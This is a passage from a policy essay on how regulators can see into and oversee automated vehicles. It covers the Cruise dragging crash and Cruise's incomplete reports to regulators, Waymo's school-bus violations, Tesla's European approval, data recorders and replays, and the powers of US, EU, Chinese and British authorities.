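Fixed software may also be harder to define in cars that take instructions. Suppose a car stores a note that its regular passenger dislikes waiting behind bicycles, and its VLA model reads the note at the start of every trip. The network's weights haven't changed, but the car now passes cyclists sooner than the car the authority tested. To protect cyclists, the rule should cover the notes a car stores as well as its trained weights.

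## What regulators must be able to see and know

Jamie Hodsdon, who argued at York for judging only a vehicle's output, warned that this approach depends heavily on regulators' skills. A cyclist can tell that a car passed too close, but an official deciding whether to take the whole fleet off the road also has to find out how often this happens, why, and whether the company's fix works. The company holds most of that information, so the official needs the legal power to get it and enough expertise to notice what is missing.

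### The robotaxi that moved again

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car in the next lane. The driverless car belonged to Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement with the company, the car braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved off and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with severe injuries.

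Cruise had a 45-second video that combined nine views and showed all of this. The version it showed to journalists ended just before its own car hit her. That version correctly showed that a hit-and-run driver had caused the first collision, but it omitted the dragging.

The full video showed that the car moved again, but only the car's internal data could explain why. Fortune (2024) reported that the system had classified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over. Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, lists further failures in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024). The software did not recognise that the other car was about to hit the woman, and it lost track of her afterwards. It also failed to detect that the car was dragging her, although her legs were partly visible in one camera's view.

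Pulling over after a crash is normally a safety measure, similar to the "safe condition" that the German ethics commission wants a vehicle to reach in an emergency. An assessor who checked only whether the car pulled over after a collision would have passed the Cruise car. Koopman argues that Cruise could have avoided the dragging with a more cautious policy, such as having the car stay still after hitting a pedestrian until remote staff confirmed that it could move. That policy would have delayed other traffic, so the choice was partly ethical, and a regulator could have asked about it before any crash.

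Cruise's staff knew about the dragging long before some regulators did. An investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise and GM, found that more than 100 employees knew before the company briefed officials on 3 October (Cruise, 2024). Koopman's *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) adds that the remote assistance team seems to have known almost immediately. Cruise's representatives planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the meetings, a poor internet connection probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) maintained that Cruise had shown it only part of the video. Quinn Emanuel, which did not interview the regulators, could not establish which version the DMV saw.

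NHTSA received the full video on 3 October, before Cruise filed its first written report later that day. Neither that report nor the next one, on 11 October, mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November, ten days after the DMV had suspended the company's driverless permit. Before then, officials could have seen the dragging by playing the video to the end. They could also easily have asked whether the car moved again after the impact.

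Cruise paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million, and later admitted in a criminal case that it had filed a false report. The civil settlement also required it to report to NHTSA every 90 days on its mileage in each ZIP code, its significant software updates, its known traffic violations (whether or not it was fined for them), and the measures it used to decide whether to expand or shrink its service. This is a good list for any regulator, although checking fairness would also require figures for each kind of road user. There was little time to see how well the reporting requirement worked, because GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, less than three months after the settlement.

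### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Outsiders had the first evidence that Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, whereas in the Cruise case the company had the evidence first. American states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 somebody in Atlanta filmed a Waymo car driving around such a bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation the next month. In Austin, the school district found 19 violations in about three months using cameras on its own buses. It told Waymo that at least five had occurred after the company said it had changed the software.

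Waymo announced a recall of about 3,000 vehicles in December 2025. A software recall doesn't require taking cars to a workshop, and Waymo had already installed the new version by 17 November. The recall put the defect and the remedy on the public record, but NHTSA does not test a remedy before a company uses it. The district's cameras kept recording violations after 17 November.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal body that investigates accidents, opened its own inquiry in January 2026. Its preliminary report describes a car that stopped for a bus in Austin and asked a remote worker whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered no, and the car drove past. Footage from the bus camera would look the same if the perception software had failed, but a worker's error requires better training or rules for staff, while a software failure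 requires a change to the network. Preliminary reports do not give a probable cause, and the NTSB often takes more than a year to reach one. In December 2025, NHTSA sent Waymo detailed questions about the violations and the software changes.

A school district's cameras also can't show how many stopped buses the cars waited for or passed legally. Suppose the cars met 2,000 stopped buses before an update and passed 20 of them illegally, a rate of 1%, then met 200 after the update and passed none illegally. (The 2,000 and 200 are invented.) Even if the update had changed nothing, the chance of no violations over 200 buses would be 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To judge the remedy, an authority therefore needs the number of encounters from Waymo as well as the number of violations from the district.

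Waymo's low injury rates did not show that its cars were passing school buses illegally, because a car can do this many times before a child is in the way.

### Tesla's approval in Europe

Tesla's FSD Supervised, which the company has renamed Tesla Assisted Driving, requires constant supervision by a human driver, so it does not make the car autonomous. The European dispute over it is still a useful case because other governments now have to decide whether to trust the judgement of RDW, the Dutch authority that approved it.

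RDW ran its own tests, checked whether Tesla's data was complete, accurate and verifiable, and examined how the company had collected it. Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading 'Full Self-Driving' safety data to European regulators* (June 2026) later revealed problems with the American statistics that Tesla had used in seeking approval. RDW told Reuters that it "does not rely on marketing claims or external statistics". An authority with its own test equipment and data experts has some protection against misleading figures.

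Outsiders, however, can't check RDW's work, because it has published the amount of testing but not the results. RDW described the system in April as safer than other driver assistance systems, and by June as "at least as safe", but it published no figures that would let a reader judge either claim.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group in Brussels, sent RDW nine questions and attached them to its letter to the European Commission, *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026). ETSC asked for evidence that the system improves safety beyond what mandatory features such as automatic emergency braking already achieve. It asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other member states, and how RDW had assessed the risk that drivers would come to rely too much on the system over weeks or months. It also objected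 that the committee of member states that decides on EU-wide approval meets in private, so groups like ETSC have no formal chance to contribute.

ETSC also pointed to American investigations into Tesla cars that ran red lights and failed to warn drivers when glare or something else impaired the cameras. RDW says the American and European versions of the software are not comparable. If so, faults in the American version and favourable American safety statistics are equally weak evidence about the safety of the European version.

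Nordic officials asked RDW about speeding, winter safety and the product's name at a committee meeting in May, according to EV Magazine's *Tesla FSD Hits a Roadblock in Brussels*. The clearest disagreement was over speed. The version that RDW approved let a driver set the car to exceed the posted limit by up to 50%, or 75 km/h where the limit is 50. Assuming the same braking and response time as for the parked vans earlier, a car needs about 41 metres to stop from 75 km/h and about 21 metres from 50. After pressure from France, Germany and others, Tesla asked to reduce the margin to 10%, and RDW agreed in November, as Afonso (2026) reported in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*. The margin now resets to zero each time the car starts, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

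That margin was a number in a settings menu, so nobody needed to look inside a neural network to find it. It saved the driver time by making other people less safe. RDW accepted it after 18 months of work, while other governments objected. Better access to the software would not have settled the disagreement, which was about what a driver should be allowed to do.

The committee may vote on 15 December 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. France announced on 4 December that it would vote in favour, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026), and has asked Tesla for closer monitoring on French roads. Jakobi reports that twelve states, not including Germany, have recognised the Dutch approval so far, and that the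 Commission expects further technical changes before any approval. If the proposal fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

In a June letter to transport ministers, *Tesla "FSD (Supervised)"* (2026), ETSC asked who would investigate if something went wrong, since Europe has no equivalent of the NTSB. In July, a Swiss official asked RDW whether it would analyse monitoring data for the countries that adopt its approval. According to ETSC (2026), RDW answered that it would contact a country's authorities if a situation arose there. That arrangement is weak for software that behaves the same way in every country, because a fault that appears once in Denmark and once in Italy may look like two unrelated mistakes.

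### Recorders, replays and commentary

Regulators can learn why a car acted as it did without obtaining all its software, most simply from a recorder. The event data recorder in an ordinary car stores a few seconds of speed, braking and similar data around a crash. Recorders for automated driving typically also store when the system was on and whether it asked a human to take over. The UN regulations of June 2026 require more safety-relevant data. An authority investigating whether a car met an ethical requirement would also want the list of objects the car detected, its predictions for each, the path it chose and the main alternatives it rejected.

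A car can't store all its camera footage, so something has to trigger saving it. Crashes and hard braking are obvious triggers, but they would miss a close pass without braking. The authority should therefore be able to ask for a random sample of ordinary driving, such as every hundredth time the car passes a bicycle.

With a good recording, an investigator can replay the event in simulation. The developer loads the software version that was driving, feeds it the recorded sensor data and confirms that it makes the same decision. The investigator then changes one thing at a time. For the Cruise crash, the investigator might give the software the information that a person was under the car, to see whether the car would have stayed still. In another replay, the investigator might make the software wait for a remote worker. The investigator chooses the changes and sees the results, while the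 network's weights stay on the company's computers.

This works only if the developer has kept the old version and the authority can confirm that the developer is running it. The authority could store a digital fingerprint of each approved version, a short code that changes if anyone alters the software, and check it against the developer's copy before the replay. Replays also become less reliable the longer they run. If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, the recording can't show how the driver behind would have reacted, so the replay has to use a model of that driver.

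Digital commentary driving borrows from the training of police drivers, who talk through what they see and plan to do while an instructor listens. Nick Reed, a British transport consultant, has proposed an equivalent for automated vehicles, in which the car reports in a standard format what it perceives and plans to do. As it approaches the parked vans, the car might report that they block its view of the pavement and that it is slowing to 30 km/h. An examiner in the passenger seat could check this report against the street. The examiner could then distinguish a car that slowed for the vans from one that slowed because it mistook a shadow for a speed bump, even though both would behave alike on that street.

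In San Francisco, a truthful commentary would have reported that the car had detected a side impact and no pedestrian nearby, and that it planned to pull over. Anyone who compared those reports with the video could have found the fault in minutes. But the commentary has to reflect what controls the car, so an authority would first have to test whether it does, much as Manalu and colleagues tested the explanations that driving models give.

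IEEE 7001, a standard whose drafting group Alan Winfield chaired, can be used to specify how much a system should reveal and to whom. It defines levels of transparency from 0 (none) to 5 separately for users, the general public, certifiers, accident investigators and expert witnesses. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4 the user can also ask what it would do in a hypothetical situation. For investigators, the higher levels require a record of the system's decisions and the reasons for them, but an end-to-end model may have no reasons in a form that anyone can record. Whoever applies the standard chooses the levels, so an authority could demand a high level for investigators and a much lower one for passengers, who may only want to know why the taxi has stopped.

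### Explainability in Britain

None of these tools appears in Britain's draft safety principles. Respondents to the government's 2025 call for evidence suggested explainability as a principle, and some listed "transparent and risk-based decision taking" among the behaviours particular to automated vehicles. In *Automated vehicles*, the government replies that explainability and cyber resilience are "best dealt with elsewhere". It then names the document that sets out its approach to cyber security, but none for explainability.

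The omission is defensible, because the principles describe good driving, and a car can drive well even if its decisions can't be explained. Other parts of the British system provide some of what explainability would. The Automated Vehicles Act lets the authorities demand data and creates an independent investigation function. The government also leaves taking part in investigations and sharing lessons from incidents to other parts of the regime, such as the conditions of an authorisation.

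All of this would help an investigator establish what happened, but it does not clearly require a developer to build a car so that the reasons for its decisions can be recovered. A British inspector investigating why a car crossed a solid line might have no explanation to examine. The government could fix this by making a minimum record of decisions a condition of authorisation.

### What four governments can demand

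In the United States, NHTSA's powers are strongest after a car is on the road. It can inspect vehicles, investigate, and require a company to file reports or answer specific questions, with a penalty for each day of refusal. One request to Tesla covered all versions of FSD and the hardware, software and data that contribute to how it works. California can also suspend a company's permit, as it did with Cruise, and a 2024 state law lets police send a company a notice when its driverless car breaks a traffic rule. The same law provides for emergency messages that order a fleet to keep out of an area, which the California DMV took into account in its new regulations. But NHTSA lost roughly a quarter of its staff in 2025, and it needs people to read the data it has the right to demand.

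EU authorities can refuse approval before sale. The EU's type-approval law also entitles them and their technical services to see whatever software and algorithms they consider necessary, so RDW has the legal power to examine Tesla's network, although it has published no account of it. After sale, the Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 per vehicle. The 2022 regulation on automated driving requires assessors to be competent in the car industry's main safety standards, but it does not require comparable expertise in machine learning or ethics. Authorities also differ in capacity. RDW issues about 50,000 type approvals a year and could spend 18 months on a single system. Many smaller states could not repeat that work, which is a good reason for them to accept RDW's approval and for RDW to publish more of its evidence.

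China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology has close control over software updates. In February 2025, it and the market regulator required manufacturers to file updates with the government before sending them to cars. A Chinese official could in principle stop an update that reduced the gap cars leave when overtaking cyclists before it reached any car, whereas an American company can install such an update before any official reviews it. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether anyone checks for such changes. In December 2025, the ministry gave its first permits for cars that let the driver look away in some conditions, limiting one model to 50 km/h and another to 80 km/h on specified roads. A national standard for recorders in automated vehicles took effect in January 2026.

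Britain has some of the strongest powers on paper. The 2024 Act allows fines and the suspension of an authorisation, and makes it a crime for a company to withhold safety information or give false information. Under the Act, two written reports that left out the dragging of a pedestrian might well have led to a prosecution. The Act also provides for independent inspectors. *Connected & Automated Mobility 2025*, an earlier UK government policy paper, had recommended them for serious, complex and high-profile collisions. However, the government does not plan to have the full system working until the second half of 2027, so nobody knows yet how well the authorities will use these powers.

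Staffing is harder to compare than powers, because authorities rarely publish how many of their engineers can assess a trained network. Britain has at least brought driving examiners and vehicle engineers together to write its behavioural competencies, and RDW's proposed standard, a driver good enough to train as an examiner, draws on similar experience. Examiners are probably better than engineers at recognising inconsiderate overtaking, but less likely to notice that a company has counted violations but not encounters, or that a simulated cyclist never wobbles. An authority that can't hire specialists who would notice such flaws could borrow them. ETSC's spokesman similarly told Reuters that Tesla should give its data to a university for independent verification.

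### What a regulator can obtain today

| Ethical requirement | Evidence needed | Who holds it | Can a regulator obtain it now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No use of personal characteristics in a forced choice | What information reaches the planner, and simulated swaps of one person for another | The developer | Partly. EU authorities can demand access to the software, but no official swap test exists |
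| Fair distribution of risk | Injuries and distance driven, for each kind of road user, with a human benchmark | The developer has the mileage; police and hospitals have much of the benchmark | Partly. NHTSA can demand the figures, but small groups have too few injuries to compare |
| Special care for those most at risk | Overtaking gaps, speeds past hidden pavements, near misses and the number of encounters | Anyone on the street can measure gaps and speeds; the developer has the rest | Yes for gaps and speeds, through unannounced tests. The rest usually takes a specific request |
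| Breaking a traffic rule only with good reason | The violation, what the car detected and which alternatives it rejected | Bystanders, police and bus cameras have the violation; the developer has the reasons | The violation, often. The reasons only if the car recorded them |
| Safe conduct and honest accounts after a crash | Full video, sensor logs, messages from remote staff and a replay on the same software | The developer | Largely yes in the United States. Britain's powers are not yet fully in force, and Europe has no common investigator |
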